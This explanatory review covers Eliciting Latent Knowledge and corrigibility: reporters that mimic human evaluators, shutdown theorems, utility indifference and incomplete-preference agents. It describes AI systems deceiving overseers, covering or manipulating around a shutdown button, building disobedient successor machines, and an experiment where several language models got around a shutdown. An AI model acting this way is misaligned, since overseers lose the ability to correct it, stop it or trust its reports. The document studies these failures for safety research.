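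The true diagram of the environment may differ from the AI's own picture of it, which represents the AI's beliefs. An answer is truthful if it is correct, whatever the AI believes. An answer y is honest if no other value of Y is more probable given the AI's beliefs and evidence. In symbols, for every possible value ŷ,

Pr<sub>A</sub>(Y = y | evidence) ≥ Pr<sub>A</sub>(Y = ŷ | evidence),

where Pr<sub>A</sub> is the probability according to the AI's own picture. A football referee who trusts linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes make an honest mistake. For an AI that is capable enough and has enough evidence to work out the right answer, honest and truthful answers coincide.

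This definition avoids the dispute about knowledge by referring only to beliefs, though it assumes that the AI has a single coherent set of them. It also requires a best guess rather than a degree of confidence, so an AI that thinks there is a 49% chance the diamond is gone is honest if it says the diamond is there. The owner would probably want to know about that 49% chance.

The biggest simplification is the assumption that the AI's model of the world contains the same variables as the true diagram, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. This sets aside ontology mismatch, because "the diamond" then has an exact counterpart in the AI's beliefs. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this, and ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about something with no counterpart in the AI's model.

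### How the two reporters come apart

Suppose that 10,000 possible plans would each produce a video of a sparkling stone on the pedestal. The diamond is there in 9,900 of them, so someone who has only the video should be 99% confident that it is there. In 50 of the 10,000 plans, the log also shows an unusual sequence of arm movements, and in 49 of those 50 the stone is a glass copy. An AI that understands the log and sees that sequence should put the chance that the diamond is there at 2%.

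Suppose also that people label every training scene correctly and that none of these scenes includes the unusual sequence. The table compares the two reporters' answers to "is the diamond there?"

| Scene | Chance that it is there, from the video alone | Chance from all the AI's evidence | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: an ordinary day | 99% | 99.5% | Yes | Yes |
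| Training: a thief carries it off on camera | Near 0% | Near 0% | No | No |
| After training: the arm swaps in a glass copy | 99% | 2% | Yes | No |

Both reporters get full reward on every training scene. Across the 50 plans with the unusual sequence, the direct translator is right 49 times and the human simulator is right once. The direct translator's one mistake is honest, because "no" was the best guess given the AI's evidence.

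Christiano and colleagues also describe differences in how the reporters reach their answers. The direct translator needs a rule for each human concept, but no account of how people reason. The human simulator needs a complete account of how people reason, but uses only the video and the actions from the AI. It answers with what a person would believe after seeing those, whereas the direct translator answers with what the person should believe.

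### What the theorems prove

The main theorem, numbered 5.2, concerns training that rewards agreement with an evaluator's best guess. It has two conditions:

1. The evaluator never makes a mistake in the situations available for training, but would make one in some other situation.
2. The training strategy is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

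Training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of one that answers honestly. The proof compares a reward for the most probable answer with a reward for the evaluator's answer. Both rewards favour exactly the same behaviour while the evaluator makes no mistakes, so an agent that aims to match the evaluator is optimal in training. Once the evaluator makes mistakes, the agent repeats them.

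The proof depends mainly on the condition of indifference, which real training does not meet. Developers usually train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors, and this may find some reporters more easily than others. If it always found the direct translator, rewarding behaviour alone would be enough. The theorem therefore does not support Friedl and colleagues' stronger summary, that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. It does show that anyone who relies on gradient descent to find the direct translator needs some reason to expect that it will, and that the feedback cannot provide one.

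Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make mistakes in training. A mistake is learnable if the evaluator's most likely verdict, given the AI's evidence, differs from the most likely truth. An agent is robustly capable if it chooses optimally for the training reward under any change in the environment. If there are learnable mistakes, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. For example, if training included the glass copies and people always labelled them as diamonds, "yes" would earn full reward and the honest answer would earn nothing. Random mistakes are less harmful. If people mislabel 5% of scenes at random, the correct answer still earns the reward 95% of the time.

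This theorem holds for almost all environments with a single decision and a single reward, provided that the AI's answer affects only its reward and the best policy depends on how the environment works. It also requires the AI's beliefs to be accurate, which Friedl and colleagues take from an earlier result about highly capable agents. An AI fooled by the glass copy would also answer "yes", but its answer would be honest.

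Christiano and colleagues had already noticed that mistaken labels favour the human simulator. Collecting a billion labels without an error would require an error rate of around one in a billion, which they think might be achievable with enough care. They also suggest searching for the few labels that most influence the reporter, then rechecking or discarding them.

### A shortage of information

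Under the conditions of Theorem 5.2, the labelled scenes do not uniquely determine the honest reporter. A computer fast enough to try every possible reporter on every labelled scene would find that both the direct translator and the human simulator fit the labels. More labelled scenes of the same kind would not help, just as listening longer cannot distinguish two differently shaped drums that produce the same frequencies.

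Extra computation could still help people produce better labels. Friedl and colleagues give two reasons a fact can be hidden from people. The AI may observe something that they cannot, as Johann Galle did in 1846 when he saw Neptune through a telescope after other astronomers had inferred its position from the orbit of Uranus. Or people may have the same data as the AI but be worse at interpreting it, like a drone operator who receives the drone's raw laser measurements but cannot make sense of them. Extra computation cannot supply a missing observation, but it could help people interpret data they already have. The theorems assume that everyone makes the best possible use of what they believe, so they leave out this benefit.

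Christiano and colleagues consider getting better labels from a person who operates the vault and tries to fool other people. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them, while an observer thinks of three others and notices nothing wrong. The operator can then correctly label a scene that the observer would get wrong, so a reporter that imitates the observer loses reward. But a reporter could simulate a more thorough person who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

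Another idea is to tell the model how good its feedback is. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to judge users' answers to one-digit sums, using rewards that often favoured agreeing with a wrong answer. Each training problem came with a label for how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, the model was given a label it had never seen, the one for a strict evaluator. It wrongly agreed 22% of the time on average, compared with 48% for a model trained without labels, though three of the nine runs with labels failed to improve.

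Part of this gain may come from the design of the rewards. If the evaluators were spread evenly over the range used in training, wrongly agreeing with the user received the same average reward as correcting them, so training did little to push the unlabelled model towards either. The labelled model could learn when corrections received more reward. The method also relies on the model generalising to an evaluator absent from training. In ELK, that would be an evaluator who sees everything, and a model could respond by giving the answers that people expect from such an evaluator.

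### The competitiveness requirement

A solution to ELK also has to be competitive. If making a system honest were far more expensive, a developer who ignored honesty could build a more capable system for the same money. Some approaches that might work in principle fail this requirement.

The most natural of these is for people to study the world, with help from AI assistants, until they understand as much as the vault's AI does and can label even the difficult scenes. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are safe and honest, which is a large concession. The plan can still fail because gradient descent may acquire knowledge more efficiently than science does. Gradient descent makes any change to the network that reduces its errors, while science is limited to changes in people's beliefs that they can understand. Their example is AlphaFold, an AI that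 predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful version might take much less compute than training a system that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

As a made-up example, suppose that training the vault's AI costs $100 million, while gaining the same knowledge through explainable research would cost $10 billion. A developer with an extra $10 million to spend on honesty could pay for a thousandth of that research. The human simulator would then have to imitate slightly better informed people, which would make little difference.

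Nobody has shown that such a gap exists. The claim does not rest on a reduction from a known hard problem, and explainable research could take less computation for some kinds of knowledge. The gap still counts as an obstacle because the game between builder and breaker only requires obstacles to be plausible.

Imitative generalisation is a proposed shortcut that searches directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them predict best. It might find in a single search what ordinary research would take far too long to discover. But the picture that predicts best might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so people who adopted it could predict the video and still be unable to label it. In that case the obstacle is ontology mismatch, which more time or computation would not remove.

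### Penalties meant to favour the direct translator

Since the labels cannot distinguish the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues try to distinguish them by how they work. As in regularisation, training would minimise the errors on labelled questions plus a penalty. If neither reporter makes errors, training selects the one with the lower penalty. They hope to base the penalty on a property that always makes it higher for the human simulator.

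Penalising complexity may not favour the direct translator over the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but the size of that model depends only on people, whereas the translation can become longer as the AI's picture of the world moves further from theirs. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. In their example, people live in the grid and recognise objects only by rough counts of the live cells in large blocks. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object. If the objects are large enough, those patterns can take more space than the rules people use to predict how the objects behave.

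Penalising computation time is more promising. Answering even one question by simulating a person may take a lot of reasoning, while the direct translator can look up what the AI has already worked out. But the lookup becomes slower as the AI's model of the world grows. Suppose simulating a person takes a billion steps and the direct translator has to read one in every thousand of the AI's variables. With 10<sup>10</sup> variables, translation takes 10 million steps, a hundredth as many as simulation. With 10<sup>13</sup> variables, it takes 10 billion steps, ten times as many as simulation.

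The direct translator could keep its advantage if imitating a person's answers required solving hard problems that the AI had already solved. The training scenes may not contain such problems. Extremely hard ones, such as breaking a code, don't help because the AI can't solve them either. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a cleverly designed set of scenes would give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

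"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising reporters that wait for the end of the AI's computation. If a thief covers the camera with a fake screen that later tears, the AI can work out that the diamond is gone before it works out whether anyone will notice, so the direct translator could answer sooner. The breaker replies with a more careful thief, who first makes the camera permanently show a safe diamond and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. The AI can then work out that people will believe the diamond is safe before it works out whether it really is. A reporter will therefore answer sooner than an honest one if it says "safe" as soon as either the diamond is certain to be safe or people are certain to believe it is.

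Another penalty applies to reporters that would work with many different AIs. The direct translator depends on the details of one AI's variables, while the human simulator needs only a video and a list of actions. A dishonest reporter can avoid this penalty by memorising a description of its AI and giving nonsense answers for any other. This takes little memory if that description is simple, such as a few physical laws that apply to an enormous number of atoms.

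A last approach is to look for suspicious patterns across many scenes. Suppose an innocent-looking action gives the AI a 49% chance of tampering with the camera and a 1% chance of really stopping the thief, but people think both chances are 1%. The diamond will look safe about half the time. A human simulator would attribute half of those cases to tampering, half to a successful defence, and almost none to both. Its reports would therefore show an unexplained negative correlation between the two events, whereas a direct translator would report them as independent. A dishonest reporter could learn to hide this pattern too. It would have to work out where people's expectations are wrong, but it might do so with a model only twice the size of theirs, using a small fraction of the computation needed to run the AI.

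Each of these penalties helps somewhat, because it narrows the range of cases in which training produces the human simulator. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that worst-case ELK has a solution at perhaps 50%.

### Mechanisms that no efficient test can tell apart

All of these penalties rely on the assumption that some computationally feasible reporter can tell a real diamond from a faked video. In 2022, ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* questioned that assumption, using an example from number theory.

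The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by taking a smaller number a and checking whether a<sup>n</sup> leaves a remainder of a when divided by n. For n = 7 and a = 2, 2<sup>7</sup> is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2, so 7 passes. For n = 9 and a = 2, 2<sup>9</sup> is 512, which leaves a remainder of 8, so 9 fails. Every prime passes for every choice of a, and nearly all other numbers fail for some choice.

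The exceptions are called Carmichael numbers, and the smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes for every a because no prime divides it twice, and because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 561 − 1, or 560. Primes and Carmichael numbers pass for different reasons, but the test's result doesn't show which reason applies.

Suppose a computer uses this test to search for a prime larger than 3 that is divisible by 3. There is no such prime, but a search for a multiple of 3 that passes with every a will eventually return 561. An AI could have the same problem if it correctly predicts that a plan will make the diamond look safe on camera, using a calculation that works the same way for real diamonds and fakes. If fakes are easier to arrange, a search for plans that make the diamond look safe will find fakes.

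ARC calls this an extremely strange situation, because the AI arguably would not know whether it was tampering. On some definitions of knowledge, this would therefore not be a failure of ELK. ARC replies that the AI could still disempower people, and that a concept as vague as knowledge is a poor reason to stop worrying about that risk.

Better tests for primes exist. The Rabin–Miller test uses the fact that if n is prime and a number's square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, the number itself must leave 1 or n − 1. For 561, 2<sup>140</sup> leaves a remainder of 67, and 67² is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 is not prime. But mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before the 1970s, when they found efficient tests without its weakness. Gradient descent might likewise find the weaker calculation and have no computationally feasible way to reach the stronger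 one.

Determinants are another example of a calculation that depends on a structure it doesn't reveal. Suppose that two workers must each do a different one of two jobs. We give each worker a number for each job, which is random if the worker can do the job and 0 if not. If one worker's numbers are a and b and the other's are c and d, the determinant is ad − bc, and each product represents one way to assign the jobs. If the determinant isn't zero, a complete assignment must exist. The same method works for 50 workers, and a computer can calculate the determinant quickly without finding an assignment.

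Neither example shows that an efficient test can be impossible. ARC knew of no case where two clearly different mechanisms give the same result and no known efficient method can tell them apart. However, this is weak evidence, partly because nobody has defined when two mechanisms count as different. Christiano guessed a 20% chance that some precise version of "different mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out camera tampering.

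If no efficient honest reporter exists in the cases that matter, penalties would fail, and so would any other reward for honesty, because training could not find such a reporter. Studying the AI's inner workings would run into the same limit. ARC suggests alternatives such as making cameras so secure that tampering with them is harder than protecting the diamond, or showing that any AI with a detailed enough understanding of the vault must be able to tell the difference. Secure cameras might work for a while, but people would have to keep them secure indefinitely against systems that have a reason to defeat them.

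Even if a test always exists, someone has to find it. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* lists three tasks in its plan for ELK: defining what counts as an explanation of a model's behaviour, finding good enough explanations, and checking whether a particular output occurred for the reason given. ARC considers finding the explanations the main technical risk because it has no simple argument that this is feasible.

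### Obfuscated models

An AI might also contain the information people want in a form that nobody can read. Cryptographers study indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong method of rewriting a program to hide how it works. If two programs have the same length and give the same output for every input, no efficient method can tell which one the rewritten code came from.

According to a 2026 overview from the Alignment Research Center, most cryptographers believe that any program, including a neural network, can be obfuscated in this way. If a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) were obfuscated, the usual methods of analysing them "would be hopeless in the worst case". People could know precisely what counts as an honest answer and have the whole network, but still have no practical way to find that answer inside it.

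A builder could object that this failure story is implausible because cryptographic obfuscation is deliberate and computationally intensive, and there is no obvious reason ordinary training would produce something like it. That is a reason to think the problem is less likely in practice, but a worst-case guarantee would need an argument that training never produces anything comparable.

ARC's plan is to watch the training process and record each new structure as it forms, so that nobody has to decipher the finished network from scratch. The record of training can be compact. For AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, a short program containing the rules and the learning method, together with the random numbers used, would in principle be enough to recreate the whole network. But being able to recreate a network does not explain how it works, and according to the overview,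 ARC does not yet have a single non-trivial example of this kind that it fully understands.

### What unlimited computation would change

Suppose people had unlimited computation and the vault's AI stayed as it was. It would no longer matter that gradient descent is more efficient than science, because people could continue explainable research for as long as they liked. They could learn to interpret the log and label the glass copies correctly, although they would still need access to the log.

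The difficulty with Carmichael numbers would also disappear, since a computer could try every possible divisor. Distinguishing mechanisms inside an AI would become a search problem too, but only once someone had defined what makes two mechanisms different.

Unlimited computation would reveal what an obfuscated network does on every possible input, but not always how the original program worked, because two different programs can have the same obfuscated form. This may not matter for ELK. If nothing in the network tracks the diamond any more, then by Christiano and colleagues' criteria there is little reason to say the network knows where it is. If something does track the diamond, an exhaustive search will include it among the candidates.

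Better search would not fix the penalties. When the human simulator is simpler or faster than the direct translator, a perfect search for the reporter with the lowest penalty would be certain to choose the human simulator. The penalties are not based on a property that reliably identifies the honest reporter.

Fixed labels would also still be inadequate, because both reporters fit them perfectly. If nothing in the AI's picture of the world clearly corresponded to a diamond, people would still need a rule for choosing the honest translation, even if they could list every possible one.

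## Corrigibility and its competing definitions

Researchers start from different rules when they define corrigibility. Some list particular behaviours around an off switch, while others describe a general disposition to help people stay in control, so an AI can satisfy one definition and violate another. In ELK, by contrast, researchers broadly agree on the rule but argue about what "know" means.

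### A list of behaviours and a broad disposition

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. At a minimum, it must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive them. It should also repair safety measures, such as a broken shutdown button, or at least report the damage. And it must preserve people's ability to correct it as it rewrites itself or builds other systems.

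Most of their paper concerns a smaller problem, an AI with a shutdown button and an ordinary goal, such as shipping orders, that its programmers may have specified badly. They look for a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, such that an AI maximising its expected score would meet five requirements:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
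3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It builds other systems only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal as well as it can.

Christiano (2017), in an essay also called *Corrigibility*, uses the word much more broadly. He wants AI systems that help him, among other things, find out whether he built the right AI, correct his mistakes, stay informed about what the AI is doing, clarify his preferences, and keep effective control of his resources. Such an AI would turn off because the person in charge wants it to, without any careful balancing of incentives.

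Christiano doesn't expect anyone to find a simple specification of corrigibility that an algorithm could use, though he gives about even odds that there is some clean concept people could state in advance. He argues that a rough version may be enough, because corrigibility is a "broad basin of attraction". Suppose a warehouse AI wrongly believes that its manager cares more about speed than about breakages. If it is trying to do what the manager really wants, it has a reason to accept correction and to build successors that understand the manager better. But if speed has become its own goal and it cooperates only because that serves the goal, it has a reason to resist correction. Christiano warns that this second kind of cooperation can collapse because of a slight difference in values.

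If he is right, a vague definition of corrigibility matters little for an AI that starts well inside the basin. But a worst-case guarantee also has to cover AIs near the edge, which nobody has defined. Whether an AI is inside the basin depends on why it cooperates, so finding out could require eliciting its latent knowledge.

### Formal definitions of shutdown

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) reduces the problem to three requirements: the AI should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, should not try to prevent or cause a press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replaces the button with any request to shut down, limits the requirements to specified circumstances, and lets the AI encourage people to shut it down.

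This last change matters if, for example, the warehouse AI detects a fire in its own battery room and calls the manager to have itself switched off. Read literally, Thornley's requirements forbid the call because the AI is trying to get its shutdown button pressed. Thorstad's version permits it, and Christiano's definition counts it as helpful.

Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) defines success by results. In its model, an AI acts, a person responds, and the AI then decides whether to obey. The AI solves the shutdown problem if the person's expected utility is not negative. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that neither benefit nor corrigibility guarantees the other. An AI that disables its off switch and then does something slightly useful leaves people better off, but it isn't corrigible. An AI that asks permission for everything is corrigible,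 but it does harm if its overseer approves harmful actions without checking them.

Companies also need working definitions. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, meant to guide their development from 2027. The 37-page draft aims to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It bans certain actions, and Microsoft is inviting feedback on it (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). The draft reflects growing industry concern about keeping future AI under human control, according to *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Its aim of meaningful control is closer to Christiano's broad aim than to a rule about a shutdown button.

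A judge who knew every relevant fact could identify some violations of each definition, but would be unsure about others.

| Definition | A clear violation | A case that informed judges could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues' list | The AI bolts the door to the button room | The AI talks the manager out of pressing the button, using only true statements |
| Christiano's disposition | The AI hides its own mistake from the manager | The AI helps the manager "clarify" a preference, and the manager ends up wanting something new |
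| Thornley's three requirements | The AI keeps shipping orders after a press | The AI stops, but forklifts running its software do not |
| Carey and Everitt's standard | The AI's work leaves everyone worse off | The AI makes deliveries cheaper and jobs duller |
| Microsoft's draft | The AI ignores a shutdown command | The AI writes every report on which the managers base their decisions |

### Obeying the button and influencing the person

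The requirement that an AI stop when someone presses the shutdown button is the easiest to check, but it is not completely clear. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI in the middle of constructing a building. If it drops control of its heavy machinery at once, it may injure people nearby. If it has to dismantle what it has started, parts of it must keep running for hours or days. Programmers can resolve much of this ambiguity by writing a shutdown procedure for each machine.

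Unclear instructions cause similar trouble in experiments. Thorstad describes a test in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88–95% of runs. They had been told to finish the problems and had not been told to allow the shutdown, so it is debatable whether they disobeyed anyone. Adding an instruction to allow it cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a separate study of three models, Rajamanoharan and Nanda eliminated the behaviour by also explaining how to comply. Clearer instructions can therefore settle many cases in which it is uncertain whether a model should stop.

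Better wording helps much less with the condition "does not manipulate the person at the button". Suppose the warehouse manager is walking towards the button because orders are late, and doesn't know that a drum of solvent is leaking. The AI says, truthfully, that stopping now would delay 40 deliveries of medicine. It says this because it predicts that the manager will turn back, and it doesn't mention the leak because it predicts that a manager who knew about it would press the button.

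The AI has not manipulated anyone if manipulation means saying something false, but it has if manipulation means choosing words for their effect on whether someone presses the button. By the second definition, shouting "wait, there's someone under the crane!" to delay a press that would drop a load on a worker would also be manipulation. A third definition, that the AI manipulates people if it leads them to a decision they would not make with all the relevant facts, fits both examples better. The manager would have pressed the button after hearing about the leak, and would have waited after hearing about the worker.

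The third definition fails when the AI changes what people want. Over a year, the AI might make the manager so fond of automation that they would leave it running even if they knew about the leak. A judge who knew every word the AI said and everything the manager would do in any situation would still have to choose between applying the manager's old priorities and the new ones.

Christiano is more optimistic. He thinks a capable AI would find it relatively easy to tell whether a person is being misled, compared with planning the deception. That is plausible for lies and hidden leaks, and an AI that avoided every clear case would be a great improvement. But an AI trying to keep running has a reason to look for cases just outside the definition of deception. Soares and colleagues reject adding a penalty for deception because it would encourage an AI to find exotic ways of changing people's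 beliefs that don't count as deception.

They also consider a simple formal criterion for manipulation: the AI sacrifices some progress on its ordinary goal in order to change the chance that its programmers press the shutdown button. They point out that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. For example, an AI might put extra effort into making a new system safe, which reassures its programmers and makes them less likely to press the button. This meets the criterion, but it is exactly what the programmers want the AI to do.

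### Removing the incentive with utility indifference

An alternative is to leave manipulation undefined and remove the AI's reason to attempt it. In utility indifference, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, the AI expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. Let U<sub>N</sub> be the score for ordinary work and U<sub>S</sub> the score for shutting down properly. After the AI takes an action a, its total score is

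U = U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button, and U = U<sub>S</sub> + f(a) if someone does,

where the correction term is

f(a) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press, a] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | press, a].

E means the AI's expectation, given that it took action a and that the button was or wasn't pressed.

Suppose the AI expects 10 points from a day's work and 0 from shutdown, and there is a 50% chance that the manager presses the button. Without the correction, leaving the button alone is worth 5 points. Covering it means losing one order but guarantees 9 points, so the AI covers it. If the designers raise the score for shutdown to 20, leaving the button alone is worth 15 points and pressing it is worth 20, so the AI presses it.

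With the correction, f is 10 − 0 = 10. Leaving the button alone is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (0 + 10) = 10 points. The total would still be 10 if the chance of a press were 10% or 90%, so the AI gains nothing by changing that chance. Covering the button lowers both the expected value of work and f to 9, so the AI would score one point less. Once someone presses the button, later actions can't change f, so the AI gets its best score by maximising U<sub>S</sub>, which means shutting down.

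Only the requirement about building other systems fails. Suppose the AI is writing software for forklifts, and making them obey shutdown commands would lower the AI's score by a tenth of a point. If they don't obey, they will keep driving after a shutdown, which has a value of −1,000 under U<sub>S</sub>.

| Forklift software | Expected U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses | Expected U<sub>S</sub> if someone presses | Correction f | Total either way |
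|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys shutdown | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Ignores shutdown | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The AI builds the disobedient forklifts because the correction term fully offsets the damage. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how small the saving or how large the damage.

Utility indifference can also give the AI a reason to press its own button. In one example, the AI gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press] is 10, and the correction makes a press worth 10 too. The AI therefore builds the arm, because the formula values a plan to press the button after bad news as if the plan prevented the bad news.

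Soares and colleagues thought counterfactual reasoning might fix the coin problem, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) takes a similar approach. It scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the AI had rejected any update to its goals. If a press counts as an update, the arm is worth only 5 points, because tails would still bring nothing if the AI ignored the press. The method induced corrigible behaviour in gridworlds (simple simulated mazes) and in language models that received the new goals through their prompts. The paper also describes a recursive version that covers new agents the AI creates, a case where utility indifference fails.

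### Thornley's theorems

Soares and colleagues studied AIs that maximise expected utility. Thornley asks which weaker assumptions are enough to cause the same problem. The agent has three options. It can leave the button alone, with, say, a 50% chance that someone presses it. It can try to prevent a press, lowering the chance to 10%, or try to cause one, raising it to 90%. These options change only the chance of a press, not what happens once the button is pressed or if it never is.

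Under the First Theorem's six premises, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers a press will try to cause one. A "prospect" here is a set of possible futures with probabilities attached.

1. The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on which other options it has.
2. Its preferences are transitive. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
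3. It prefers a higher chance of the better prospect.
4. If it is indifferent between two prospects, then shifting probability from one to the other inside a gamble makes no difference to it.
5. It plans by predicting what it would choose at the next step, and uses the prediction to decide what to do now.
6. It does not care in itself whether it has interfered with the button.

Suppose the agent prefers working to shutting down. It predicts the working day that would follow each option (premise 5). It considers a day reached by interfering no worse than the same day reached honestly (premise 6), so the three options differ only in the chance of working (premise 4). Preventing a press gives the highest chance of working, 90%, so the agent prefers it (premise 3). The first two premises let these comparisons combine into a single ranking.

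An agent could escape the theorem by having no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one. An agent has complete preferences if, for any two prospects, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. A useful agent that ships orders prefers shipping more to shipping fewer. If its preferences are complete and it is indifferent between shutting down and shipping 10 orders, it must prefer 11 orders to shutdown, and shutdown to 9 orders. It can therefore be indifferent to the button at only one level of success.

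By the Third Theorem, patient agents will also accept a loss to interfere with the shutdown button. Suppose an agent can give up one order today to cut the chance that the button is pressed tomorrow from 50% to 10%, and would ship 10 orders tomorrow if it were still running. Giving up the order gains it four expected orders tomorrow. If it values tomorrow's orders half as much as today's, those four are worth two of today's, so it gives up the order. If it values them a tenth as much, they are worth 0.4, so it doesn't. This trade-off is unwelcome because useful work often requires patience.

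Thorstad accepts the First Theorem but objects that it describes an agent nobody has asked to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request can also change an AI's behavior by changing its beliefs. Suppose the warehouse AI expects to ship 10 orders and estimates a 0.1% chance of a fire that would lose 1,000 orders. Continuing is then worth 10 − 1 = 9 orders. If an urgent request to stop raises its estimate to 5%, continuing is worth 10 − 50 = −40 orders, and the AI has a reason to stop. An AI that cares about people's wishes may also mind ignoring a request, which violates premise 6.

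Thorstad's criticism is fair against anyone who treats the theorem as evidence that AIs will probably resist shutdown in a catastrophe. It is less useful in worst-case alignment, where the breaker may choose an AI that doesn't trust the manager's judgement or care about the manager's wishes. Soares and colleagues give the example of an AI that aims to maximise people's internal satisfaction and might conclude that drugs are the best way to do it. It could listen carefully to complaints, since they are evidence about satisfaction, and still resist being turned off.

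### Agents with incomplete preferences

Thornley proposes giving up complete preferences. An agent has a preferential gap between two prospects if it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Unlike indifference, a gap survives small improvements to one of the prospects. For example, someone who can't choose between two careers usually still can't choose if one pays an extra £10 a year.

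Thornley proposes that an agent should have preferences only between histories of the same length, a condition called POST. Such an agent would prefer shipping 10 orders in an eight-hour day to shipping 9, but would have no preference between either of these and shipping 3 orders before a shutdown at two hours. Suppose it also compares plans one length at a time, and that covering the shutdown button would mean shipping one fewer order. It would then ship 9 orders instead of 10 if it ran for eight hours, and 2 instead of 3 if it ran for two. Covering the button is worse at every length, so the agent leaves it alone.

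Thorstad describes tests by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins in gridworlds where pressing a button makes the game last longer. They measured neutrality, which is highest when an agent is equally likely to end up with each possible game length. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores about 0.47. They also measured usefulness, the share of the available coins that an agent collects given the game's length. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both.

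Thorstad objects that this definition of usefulness can hide a large loss of reward. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100. An agent that always extends the game collects 100 coins. A neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 50.5, but its usefulness score is perfect. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure departs from the ordinary meaning of "useful".

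How much this matters depends on who should decide how long an AI runs. If people can extend a run whenever they like, an AI that won't extend its own run is behaving as intended. The drawback is harder to avoid when the AI's task requires it to stay on, as with a robot that has to recharge its own battery.

### Do the requirements contradict each other?

Two of the requirements in the 2015 list conflict when read strictly. One requires the AI to act exactly as its ordinary goal recommends until someone presses the button, so it can't give up even a tenth of a point on that goal to make its forklifts obedient. The other requires it to build only obedient systems, which means accepting that loss. No AI can do both, so the problem is overconstrained on this reading.

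Soares and colleagues notice this tension and ask how much an AI should give up to preserve its shutdown behaviour. If the answer is "everything", the AI might spend all its resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. A sensible answer lies somewhere between nothing and everything, but they don't have one. Looser wording therefore removes the contradiction, but the rule then depends on a limit that nobody has set, although an engineer could set one for a particular warehouse.

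Thornley's theorems differ in that their premises describe the agent, not the task. They show that an agent of a certain kind will fail the requirements, which leaves open whether another kind could meet them. Thornley points out that MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing AI, is already easy to shut down because it doesn't know it can be shut down and can't interfere. The difficulty begins with agents that understand the shutdown button. To guide the design of those agents, Thornley uses the theorems to look for a premise that a useful agent could safely violate. On a first look, he found none that was clearly both feasible and helpful to train away.

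Researchers have since tried several models of agency. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as part of a game in which an AI assists a person. It combines incomplete preferences with utilities in which some goods outweigh any amount of others. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) keeps utility maximisation and adds a safety layer that the AI has an incentive to protect. The proof covers a large set of "non-hostile universes", but Holtman warns that outside forces in hostile ones may be strong enough to break the layer.

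Other researchers drop a requirement. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an AI whose goal is to be shut down, so that if it escaped control, it would switch itself off instead of harming people. This gives up the rule that the AI must not cause its own shutdown button to be pressed, and they have to answer the worry that such an AI would manipulate people into pressing it. Max Harms drops the ordinary goal and makes corrigibility the AI's only aim. In an interview with Wiblin, Harms said that essentially no one had tested this in practice.

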